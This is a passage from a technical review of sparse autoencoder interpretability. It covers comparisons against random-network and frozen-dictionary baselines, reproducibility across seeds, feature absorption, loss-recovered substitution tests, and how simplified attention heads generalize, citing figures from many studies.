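A linear layer, even an untrained one, turns a sparse sum of directions into another sparse sum with the same coefficients $z$ and new directions. Real layers are nonlinear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and word vectors through a random two-layer MLP and fitted autoencoders to the data before and after. Even Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, was easier to describe sparsely afterwards. A random network may therefore both preserve the sparse structure of language and add some of its own. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect accounts for the Pythia results.

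They expected the random networks to have simpler components, and they found a measure that shows this. For each component, take the texts on which it is most active and let $p_v$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $v$. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

The entropy of a component's responses across tokens is zero if it responds to a single token and $\log 16$ if it responds equally to sixteen. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from early to late layers. In the random networks it was mostly lower and did not rise. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not evidence of learning. In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, some components had both high entropy and a high interpretability score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens and a description could still predict when they would respond.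 In the random versions, components that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions.

Someone who read only the descriptions could easily miss this difference. One component in layer 20 of a random network had a description about individuals or entities with authority over something, but its strongest examples were about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark.

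The interpretability score is not very sensitive to the dictionary either. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an autoencoder with only twice as many components as dimensions and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard one, but its components got similar interpretability scores.

Some earlier comparisons gave different results. Heap and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, which fits their own finding that the gap is wider in small models. In another study, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, unlike words, need not be sparse in the input. If so, a random network is an especially demanding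 null model for language, because text already comes divided into rare, meaningful units.

### Dictionaries with random parts

The random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained network and make part of the autoencoder random. The team used three versions to see how well an autoencoder can score when it cannot learn that part freely:

- In the frozen decoder, the components are random directions that never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
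- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each component is active are random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the components themselves.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each component starts as a random direction and can learn, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

They trained these on 500 million tokens of web text, with 73,728 components for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B, and applied several standard tests. The interpretability test resembles the one for Pythia, but the score is the share of correct judgements. Sparse probing picks the single component that best indicates a concept, such as the language of a text, and measures how accurately it classifies new examples. The causal editing test transfers some coefficients from one subject to another, say from Tokyo to Paris, and checks whether the model now gives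 Japan as the country of Paris but still gives French as the language of Parisians.

In the main results, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing. The baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline, as the full results for one autoencoder design (BatchTopK, with 160 active components) show. The Gemma results are from layer 12 and the Llama results are from layer 16.

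| Dictionary | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

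On Gemma, the probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the editing figure of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing. No single baseline performed about as well as full training on both tasks.

The differences also look larger once we consider what a useless dictionary would score. The editing score is the average of two parts, whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing gets no credit for the first and full credit for the second, so it scores about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 on Gemma is therefore close to failure. On Llama, even full training reaches only 0.53, which leaves the test almost no room to show a difference, so we can learn very little about the dictionaries from their near-equal editing scores. One frozen dictionary there failed to train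 at all and explained none of the variance, but it still scored 0.485.

Probing has a wider range of scores. Guessing scores 0.50, and the frozen encoder scores between 0.64 and 0.71 in the table with activation patterns that are random apart from their thresholds. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with any given concept by chance, and the test uses the best one.

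Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a component is active, not on the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The encoder learns freely when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, so the good scores of those baselines do not come from random activation patterns. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline. Its interpretability scores were much worse, with only about 30% of components above 0.7, compared with an average of 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. Interpretability scores therefore reflect a large part of what the autoencoder learned.

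The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A component that just meets the limit has the form

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v,$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $v$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it. Training can choose $v$ freely, so the component can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 components is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that the good scores cannot come from learning meaningful directions. The calculation excludes an exact match. It does not exclude a component that points substantially towards the feature, and this may be enough for an edit to work.

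Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, and the results support this reading. The editing score was 0.56 with completely frozen directions (drawn uniformly, like the soft-frozen ones), 0.68 with a cosine limit of 0.95, 0.71 with 0.9 and 0.73 with 0.8. Most of the improvement came from allowing the components to turn by up to 18 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues take the results as support for what they call lazy training, in which an autoencoder makes small adjustments to random directions instead of discovering new ones. They also observed that most components had barely moved after 5% of training, when the explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. But if a slight turn towards the right directions is what makes the edits work, the soft-frozen decoder has learned something about the network, and its score does not show that the editing test is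 uninformative.

The fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs. They also did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. In many of the other 19, there may be a real difference that three training runs per dictionary were too few to detect. It would be fairer to say that the frozen dictionaries come close to full training on some tests than that they "match" it.

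Even with these reservations, random directions do surprisingly well. Part of the reason is again the number of components. The closest of 73,728 random directions to a given vector in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, so it accounts for 0.8% of the squared length. Repeating this 160 times, as in the earlier calculation for planted features, would leave about 27% unexplained. An explained variance of 0.57 therefore needs no knowledge of the network's features. (The frozen decoder had some help, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to have the same covariance as the activations. With uniformly random directions the figure was 0.43.)

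### If a random network also computes something

Heap and colleagues consider an objection to their own comparison. A network with random weights still transforms its input, and a sparse autoencoder might describe that transformation correctly. The component for "papers" is an example, because the token's vector is in the activation and changing it would change the random network's output, even though that output is useless.

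The objection is correct, so an equal score does not show that the autoencoder invented its components or that they misdescribe the activations. But an analyst who reports that a language model has a component for some concept usually wants to describe what the model learned, and the score is no evidence for that if an untrained network gets the same one. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues note that AI researchers often don't state what they count as the phenomenon and what as a confounder. Token identity is part of the phenomenon if the analyst is studying what information a layer contains, but an analyst who wants to know what training added has to subtract it as a confounder.

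This objection does not apply to random dictionaries, because the learned and random dictionaries are tested on the same trained network. If frozen random directions do as well as learned ones on a test, a good score on that test does not depend on learning the directions. The learned directions may still be better in ways the test does not measure.

Trained and random networks can also have different components even when their average scores are equal. The trained model's components with high entropy and good descriptions are evidence that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The average score of a random network is the wrong comparison for a claim about one such component. An analyst who searched 73,728 components for the best detector of French text, for example, should compare it with the best of 73,728 components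 from a random network or a frozen encoder.

The fully trained dictionaries explained more variance than the frozen ones in every comparison, so they had learned something about the activations. But outperforming this null model doesn't establish that they found the directions that generated the activations. The tests with planted features showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding those directions.

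## Whether repeated fits find the same components

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so an analyst can repeat it on the same activations with a different seed and check whether the same components come back. This test needs no list of true components and no untrained network. If a component appears in one run but not in the next, the first run found it partly by luck, however convincing its description is.

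### Matching two dictionaries

The order of components in a dictionary is arbitrary, so to compare two fits, the analyst first has to pair up their components. The usual method computes the cosine between every pair of components across the two dictionaries, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. A faster rule matches each component to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several components end up with the same one. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried both rules in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that the choice made little difference.

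A pair of components usually counts as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. This is far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the nearest of 32,768 random directions to a given vector has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. But the criterion is quite loose. It allows an angle of 46 degrees, so two components can both match a third and still be perpendicular to each other. Some researchers also require a match between the encoder weights, which determine when a component is active, and others compare the coefficients on a shared set of texts. Match percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

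### Runs that differ only in the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 components, on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the components matched in both encoder and decoder. With autoencoders of 131,072 components trained on an MLP block of Llama-3-8B, 30% matched. They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35% of a typical autoencoder's components still had no match in any of the other eight.

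Many of the unmatched components had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 in a test like the one for the random Pythia networks. The component paired with it in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 and responded to characters inside longer words. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that another run would find the component, and any single run misses patterns that an analyst would find interesting.

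In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each component reappears. They called a component stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About half of the 16,384 components were stable, and a little under a tenth were unstable. The average component reappeared in about three quarters of the runs.

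The unstable components were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Their descriptions were often about spelling, such as words containing "wr", while descriptions of stable components were more often about phrases or grammatical roles. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed randomly chosen components from the reconstruction. Removing four times as many unstable components as stable ones more than made up for the difference in frequency, but it still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

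More training reduced the share of unstable components at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% by ten billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable components are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. They illustrate this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Any sum of features in the plane is another point in the plane, and many sets of directions can produce it.

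The unstable components in GPT-2 fit this picture to some extent. The subspace they span in one run also accounts well for the unstable components of other runs, but it is not very small. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable components fill between 450 and 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while equally large sets of stable ones fill about 620. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not explain every unstable component.

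When the same test was run on a GPT-2 with random weights, the components still got high interpretability scores, but few were stable across seeds. In this case, stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one where interpretability scores did not. This is a little surprising, because a random network gives each token a consistent vector, so one might expect every run to find the vectors for common tokens.

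### Runs with less data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The results below are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first column of results shows how far each autoencoder's loss recovered fell short of the reference's, averaged over several BatchTopK settings. Loss recovered is the share of the model's predictive performance that survives when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations. A strict match requires a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder.

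| Training tokens | Shortfall in loss recovered, BatchTopK | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU with $\ell_1$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.007 | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 0.002 | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 0.002 | 28.9% | 47.3% |

With 1% of the data, the BatchTopK autoencoder preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference but shared hardly any components with it. Interpretability scores were also close, on average 0.03 lower than the reference at 5 million tokens and 0.003 lower at 50 million. An analyst could not tell from these scores that the dictionaries were so different.

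Even at 5 million tokens, the dictionaries were somewhat related. Pairing components by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK components, though the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. The share of components that count as matched therefore depends heavily on the threshold. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Qwen3-8B with 50 million tokens, 73% of components matched at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

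Part of this agreement may arise because both runs started from the same random values. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs, and in two of them the component has the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of components, that would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different values. If they did share a start, the match rates are probably higher than they would be for independent runs. Comparing two independent 500-million-token runs would also show how high a match rate to expect. Judging by Paulo and Belrose's results, that rate could be well under 100%, in which case 28.9% is closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

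### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes can also disagree systematically, because the best components depend on how many the dictionary has room for. Suppose the network has a feature for pets and more specific features for dogs and cats. If the dictionary has room for only one component, the best choice points mostly in the "pet" direction and is active for both animals. With room for two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no component is active for pets in general. Here, a lack of room causes the feature splitting described earlier, not the $\ell_1$ penalty.

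In absorption, the general component remains but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. A dictionary might have one component for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". If the "lion" component's direction also includes "starts with L", the general component can stay inactive on "lion", which reduces the number of active components by one. An analyst who labeled the general component "starts with L" would be wrong about exactly those L words that have their own component.

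*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting and absorption with first-letter tests on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. If a classifier using two components does much better than one using only the best component, the feature has probably split. This happened for "L" but not for "N". Splitting was more common in autoencoders with fewer active components per input, and absorption was more common in larger, sparser ones.

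More training does not necessarily reduce absorption either. In Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, the absorption score was about 0.1 worse after 500 million tokens than after 5 million. This makes sense if the $\ell_1$ penalty favours merged components, as in the earlier "dog" and "Labrador" example, because longer training then brings the dictionary closer to an optimum that has absorption.

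### A growing list of common features

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about large dictionaries. Their theory of fixed "atomic" features, in which larger dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones, makes three predictions:

1. Many components of a small dictionary reappear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts share the components that are common in both.
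3. Large enough dictionaries contain both general features and their more specific versions.

They tested these on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. For each model, they trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 components, on about 90 million vectors, and matched decoder directions using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. The last two columns below count a component only if it has a match in *every* larger autoencoder.

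| Dictionary size | Gemini: matched in a second seed | Gemini: matched in all larger sizes | Nemotron: matched in all larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

The first prediction holds fairly well in the dictionary of 4,096 components, where about 70% of components have a match in all five larger dictionaries. In the dictionary of 32,768, fewer than half have a match in every larger dictionary, even though that requires only two matches instead of five. In dictionaries of 16,384 or more components, those that persist are mostly the ones that are active often, as the theory requires. A randomly chosen persistent component is active more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one from the same dictionary in 80–92% of cases.

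To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues divided their datasets by whether they drew on Wikipedia, and separately at random. Dictionaries of 16,384 components trained on different collections shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal components shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%. PCA is a fairly weak comparison because its components rotate easily, but the result shows that similar text collections are not enough for every method to find the same directions.

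The evidence on the third prediction is the most complicated. Peng and colleagues looked for the single component that best detected each of a set of known categories, such as a word's first one or two letters, a city's country and continent, or a species' place in the tree of life. At every level of category, average accuracy on held-out examples was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 components. In the Gemini dictionaries, a general feature also disappeared and then returned as the number of components grew. The best detector of words starting with "a" caught 96% of words starting with "ab" with 512 components, only 24% with 2,048, when "ab" had its own component, and 95% with 131,072.

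But the number of active components also rose over this range, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. The limit on active components therefore seems to have caused the loss, and the larger dictionary may not have brought the feature back. If the limits in Gemma Scope were too tight, that could also explain why its larger autoencoders had *more* absorption. A larger dictionary also offers more candidate detectors, and Korznikov and colleagues showed with frozen encoders that random detectors can do fairly well. Testing random encoders of each size would show how much of the improvement comes from having more candidates.

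### How far the findings conflict

Paulo and Belrose conclude that dictionaries seem to diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues conclude that they recover more and more stable features. Their measurements are more similar than these conclusions suggest. At 32,768 components, two seeds agreed on 42% of components in Pythia and 54% in Gemini, and the Pythia test was stricter. In both studies the share of matching components falls as dictionaries get larger, but in Gemini the number of matches rises from 470 to almost 18,000. Both can happen because the number of unreproducible components can grow faster than the number of reproducible ones.

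Peng and colleagues did not test activations from inside a language model, but Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that the pattern carries over. They trained dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 components on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Multiplying their percentages by the dictionary sizes shows that the number of stable components rose with every increase in size, in all nine layers. In layer 7 of Pythia, the unstable share jumped from 10% to 47% at the last step, but the number of stable components still grew from about 18,600 to 20,700. (These figures compare seeds at each size, so they don't show that the stable components of a small dictionary survive in a larger one.)

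How often components are active explains much of the remaining disagreement, but not all of it. Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched components that were active more often than some of those shared by all nine runs. Features crowded into a plane may be common and still have no reproducible directions. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right about this mechanism, some components will stay unstable however large the dictionary gets, and the atomic theory will need an exception for them. The theory's assumption that sparse combinations of features are distinguishable already rules out many features in one plane.

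Any well-trained dictionary will probably include a component for a common grammatical pattern. But the network may have a component for a rare behaviour even if several dictionaries lack one.

### Training for consistency

The type of autoencoder strongly affects stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders with an $\ell_1$ penalty had 81% stable components and 0.3% unstable ones, but explained only 83% of the variance. A TopK autoencoder with about the same number of active components explained 89%, but 52% of its components were stable and 10% were unstable. JumpReLU was between the two in stability and explained 90% of the variance when it used more active components.

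Wang and colleagues tried to make runs agree by training the components in a fixed order, so that the first few have to reconstruct the activation as well as possible before later ones contribute. On Gemma-2-2B, this made the early components more consistent than in Matryoshka autoencoders but lowered average consistency over the whole dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* allows negative coefficients, so that a property and its opposite can share one component, and encourages components that occur together to be nearly perpendicular. Its autoencoders had lower reconstruction error than standard TopK autoencoders, and their components agreed more across runs.

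Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the components from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This is a sensible way to discard components that turn up by chance, but a high stability score for such a dictionary is not independent evidence, because its components were selected for stability. Some components also moved back towards less reproducible directions during retraining, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

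### Agreement is not faithfulness

Repeating a fit can reveal errors that vary between runs, but not errors that the method makes every time. Runs that use the same seed agree perfectly, and PCA gives the same result every time without a seed. In the earlier example $h = (10z_1, z_2)$ with output $y = z_2$, every PCA run ranks the $z_1$ axis first, although the output does not depend on $z_1$.

Sparse autoencoders make such errors too. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on synthetic data with 100 known features. Components from two ordinary TopK runs were closer to each other (average cosine 0.57) than to the true features (0.48). For the ordered autoencoder, the average cosine was 0.66 between runs and 0.81 with the true features. We would expect about this much agreement between runs if their errors were random and independent, since $0.81 \times 0.81 \approx 0.66$. The stability of $\ell_1$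 autoencoders is also suspect, because the penalty pushes every run towards the same merged components.

A decomposition can describe the computation correctly even when repeated fits disagree. One run may find the right components while another gets stuck at a poor solution, although an analyst who has only the two dictionaries cannot tell which is which. Several choices of components may also be equally good. Suppose a network's output depends on two coordinates only through $y = z_1^2 + z_2^2$. For any perpendicular pair of unit directions in that plane, with coefficients $u_1$ and $u_2$ of either sign, $y = u_1^2 + u_2^2$. Two runs could return pairs 45 degrees apart, and both would describe the computation equally well. An analyst could justifiably say that the network uses the plane, but would have no basis for saying that it uses one particular direction within it.

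## Whether the network still behaves the same with the reconstruction in place

An analyst can test whether a dictionary keeps what the network uses by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and checking whether the network's output changes. Agreement between fits does not settle this.

### The substitution test

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical protocol for a language model, which uses 1,000 passages of 128 tokens held out from the dictionary's training data.

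1. Run the intact model on the passages and record its average next-token loss, $L_{\text{orig}}$.
2. Run it again, but at the chosen layer replace every activation $h$ with zeros. The remaining layers run as usual. Record the loss, $L_{\text{zero}}$.
3. Do the same with the reconstruction $\hat h$ in place of $h$, and record $L_{\text{rec}}$.

The loss recovered places $L_{\text{rec}}$ on a scale between the other two losses. A dictionary that always returns zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs perfectly scores 100% (*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

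Even a damaging reconstruction can score well on this scale, because setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers computed and makes $L_{\text{zero}}$, the bottom of the scale, very large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million components on GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

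Salfati's projections of GPT-2 show the same effect. Keeping 256 principal components roughly tripled the perplexity, from 47 to 145. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, so the loss rose from 3.85 to 4.98. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.82. If we take that as the baseline instead of zero ablation, the projection recovers

$$\frac{10.82 - 4.98}{10.82 - 3.85} \approx 84\%.$$

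Most people would not describe a model as 84% intact if its perplexity had tripled. The increase in loss is more informative, and Gao and colleagues make it easier to interpret by converting it into training compute. Zero ablation is usually a less extreme baseline for the output of a single MLP block than for the whole residual stream, because the rest of the stream remains.

An average loss can also stay the same while the predictions change. Suppose that the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in two places, and that with the reconstruction these become 0.8 and 0.3125. The products are equal, so the average loss is too. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this, because it compares the whole distribution of predictions $p$ with the new distribution $q$ at each position:

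$$\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

It is zero only if the two are identical.

Reconstruction error predicts fairly well how much the reconstruction harms the network's performance, as long as the dictionaries are similar. Gao and colleagues found a clear relationship between the two when they varied only dictionary size, but it did not hold when they changed the number of active components after training. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, treats a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient.

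### How much of the variance is needed

In the two-dimensional example, the component with 99% of the variance was useless to the network. Trained networks can need much less of the variance than an analyst would expect, or much more.

*Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (Harley, Stinis and colleagues, 2023) studied ResNet-18, an image classifier with 92.5% accuracy on small pictures in ten categories. The study projected the activations after each of the network's eight blocks onto the first few principal components and trained three simple classifiers on these projections. One classifies an image by its nearest training images, one picks the category with the nearest average, and the third, a support vector machine, draws flat boundaries between categories. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough for 90% of the best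 accuracy. The components needed in the second half of the network held only 20–40% of the variance, so the common rule of keeping 90% of the variance would have kept much that classification does not require.

A plausible reason is that late activations cluster tightly around one average per category. The ten averages span at most nine dimensions, even if the small remaining differences between images fill many more. But in the early blocks, the support vector machine kept improving until it had all the components, so even components with little variance carried information about the category.

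Harley and colleagues trained new classifiers instead of running ResNet-18's later layers. Their experiment therefore measures what a new classifier can extract from a few components, which may differ from what ResNet-18 extracts.

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) projected GPT-2's final layer onto 32 principal components, and perplexity rose from 29.3 to 269 even though those components held 99% of the variance. A projection trained only for reconstruction gave a perplexity of 362. Pushing the activation along the eight leading components moved the output one-fifth as much as pushing it along random directions. The output's low sensitivity to the leading components is therefore a good explanation for the mismatch in the final layer, though Salfati did not find this low sensitivity in the middle layers. The mismatch also does not occur in every model, since in three others with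 variance spread over many more directions, the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that mattered most.

Salfati also compared the 128 leading principal components of block 15 in Mistral, a larger language model, with the 128 directions that correlate best with the output of block 31, and found a 4% overlap. If overlap means the average squared cosine, two random sets of that size in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%, so the principal components matched those directions hardly better than random ones would.

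A dominant component can also distort the training of a sparse autoencoder. Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training and added it back to the reconstruction. With the same number of active components, substituting the reconstruction for the original activation then did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions. The autoencoder could describe the rest of the activation better because it no longer had to rebuild that direction.

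### Simplified transformers on new inputs

All of these tests use inputs much like those that produced the decomposition, but an analyst usually hopes for an explanation that also predicts what the network will do in unfamiliar situations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether simplified models can do this.

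They simplified attention heads, which make up a transformer's attention blocks. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can draw on. The inner products of the query with the keys, after a softmax, give the weights with which the head draws on those positions. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications:

- They projected all keys and queries onto the first $k$ singular vectors of a sample from 1,000 training sequences (much like PCA).
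- They replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small number of cluster centres from the same sample.
- They gave all the weight to the position with the highest score. This "one-hot" attention uses no data.

The main task was to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network had two layers with one head each, and vectors of 32 numbers. It learned roughly the algorithm a programmer might write, in which the first layer computes the nesting depth at each position and the second looks for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. It was almost perfect on bracket patterns absent from its training data, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

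Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer. On short strings with familiar patterns, four dimensions were enough to match nearly 100% of the original network's predictions. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still succeeded, but the simplified network often gave different answers. An analyst who relied on the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

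The simplified head tends to attend to a bracket whose depth is off by two, because the leading singular vectors separate odd from even depths clearly but neighbouring even depths less well. In the string `( [ { ( ) }`, the next bracket should close the square one, at depth 2. If the head attends to depth 4 instead, it may pick the second round bracket and predict `)`. Short strings offer few chances for this mistake. With eight dimensions the network did better, but it still failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

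With one-hot attention, the error went in the opposite direction. The simplified network matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original often gave the most weight to the right bracket but gave enough to others to make its answer wrong. An analyst who treated attention as one-hot would have expected the network to generalize better than it does.

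The low-dimensional network fails even on ordinary held-out data. In an appendix, Friedman and colleagues tested it on fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all of which have new patterns because so many patterns are possible. The results were almost identical to those on long strings with unfamiliar patterns. The "in-distribution" strings were too easy to reveal this failure because they were at most 30 brackets long, far shorter than typical training strings. Only the tests with deeper nesting involve a real change of distribution.

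The second main task, completing computer code one character at a time, does not have this problem. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer networks on functions in Java and simplified one head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals consistently better on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because the surrounding code often shows which bracket comes next.

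The gaps were larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function, both of which require the network to look up something exact. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. That head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed. On SCAN, where a network translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, there was a small gap for longer examples and none for new combinations with a familiar word.

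Fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of these gaps, but it would not help with a feature that has little variance even in varied data, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. The networks were small. Simplifying a whole circuit at once could make the mismatch worse.

### Dictionaries on unfamiliar text

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine the same problem for sparse autoencoders and transcoders in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They argue that on new kinds of text the activations occupy different directions, while the dictionary's vectors still point along the old ones.

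The argument is easiest to follow in two dimensions. Suppose that on new text the activations have average squared lengths $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ along two perpendicular axes, and that the analyst keeps a single direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the first axis. The reconstruction then loses $\lambda_1\sin^2\theta + \lambda_2\cos^2\theta$, which exceeds the smallest possible loss by

$$(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\sin^2\theta.$$

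In higher dimensions, Lim and colleagues compare the leading subspace of the dictionary with the leading subspace of the new activations. They call the distance between the two subspaces the faithfulness gap and prove that the extra loss is bounded above and below by multiples of the gap's square. As they rotated and rescaled the inputs to a toy network, both the gap and the reconstruction error grew steadily.

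Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new subspace and then refits its directions by least squares. The encoder stays the same, so the same components are active with the same coefficients. The method needs only about 2,000 activations from the new text. It reduced the change in loss on substitution from 0.047 to 0.001 for a GPT-2 transcoder on prompts designed to provoke false statements. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) instead leaves the old dictionary unchanged and trains a second one on the first one's reconstruction error, using a billion tokens for each new domain (Russian, chemistry or UN debates). With Lim and colleagues' version of this approach, the change in loss on the same GPT-2 prompts was 0.021.

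The faithfulness gap is a poor measure of faithfulness. Lim and colleagues also measured how much the model's score for its prediction falls when they remove the 32 most important components. A larger fall is better.

| GPT-2 transcoder | Faithfulness gap | Fall in the prediction's score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

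Closing the gap completely made the result worse than doing nothing. This is less surprising because the gap, like explained variance, depends only on where the activations are large. A dictionary with 32 times as many components as dimensions can also represent directions outside its leading subspace, which the gap does not measure.

Refitting the directions can also reverse an explanation. On a prompt that GPT-2 completes with "American", Lim and colleagues measured how strongly three components promote nationality words over other words. The total was −0.55 with the old directions and +1.39 with the new ones, using the same network, prompt and coefficients. The new explanation is more sensible, but an analyst would need an experiment on GPT-2 to know whether it is right.

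### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Any substitution test uses a finite sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a bound that extends to all text from the same source. Before allowances for sampling error, it is

$$R(M) \le R(\text{proxy}) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta.$$

$R(M)$ is the average loss of the original model $M$ in bits per token. Before computing this loss, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's predictions in equal parts with uniform guessing, which keeps the loss within a range of width $\Delta$ (about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B).

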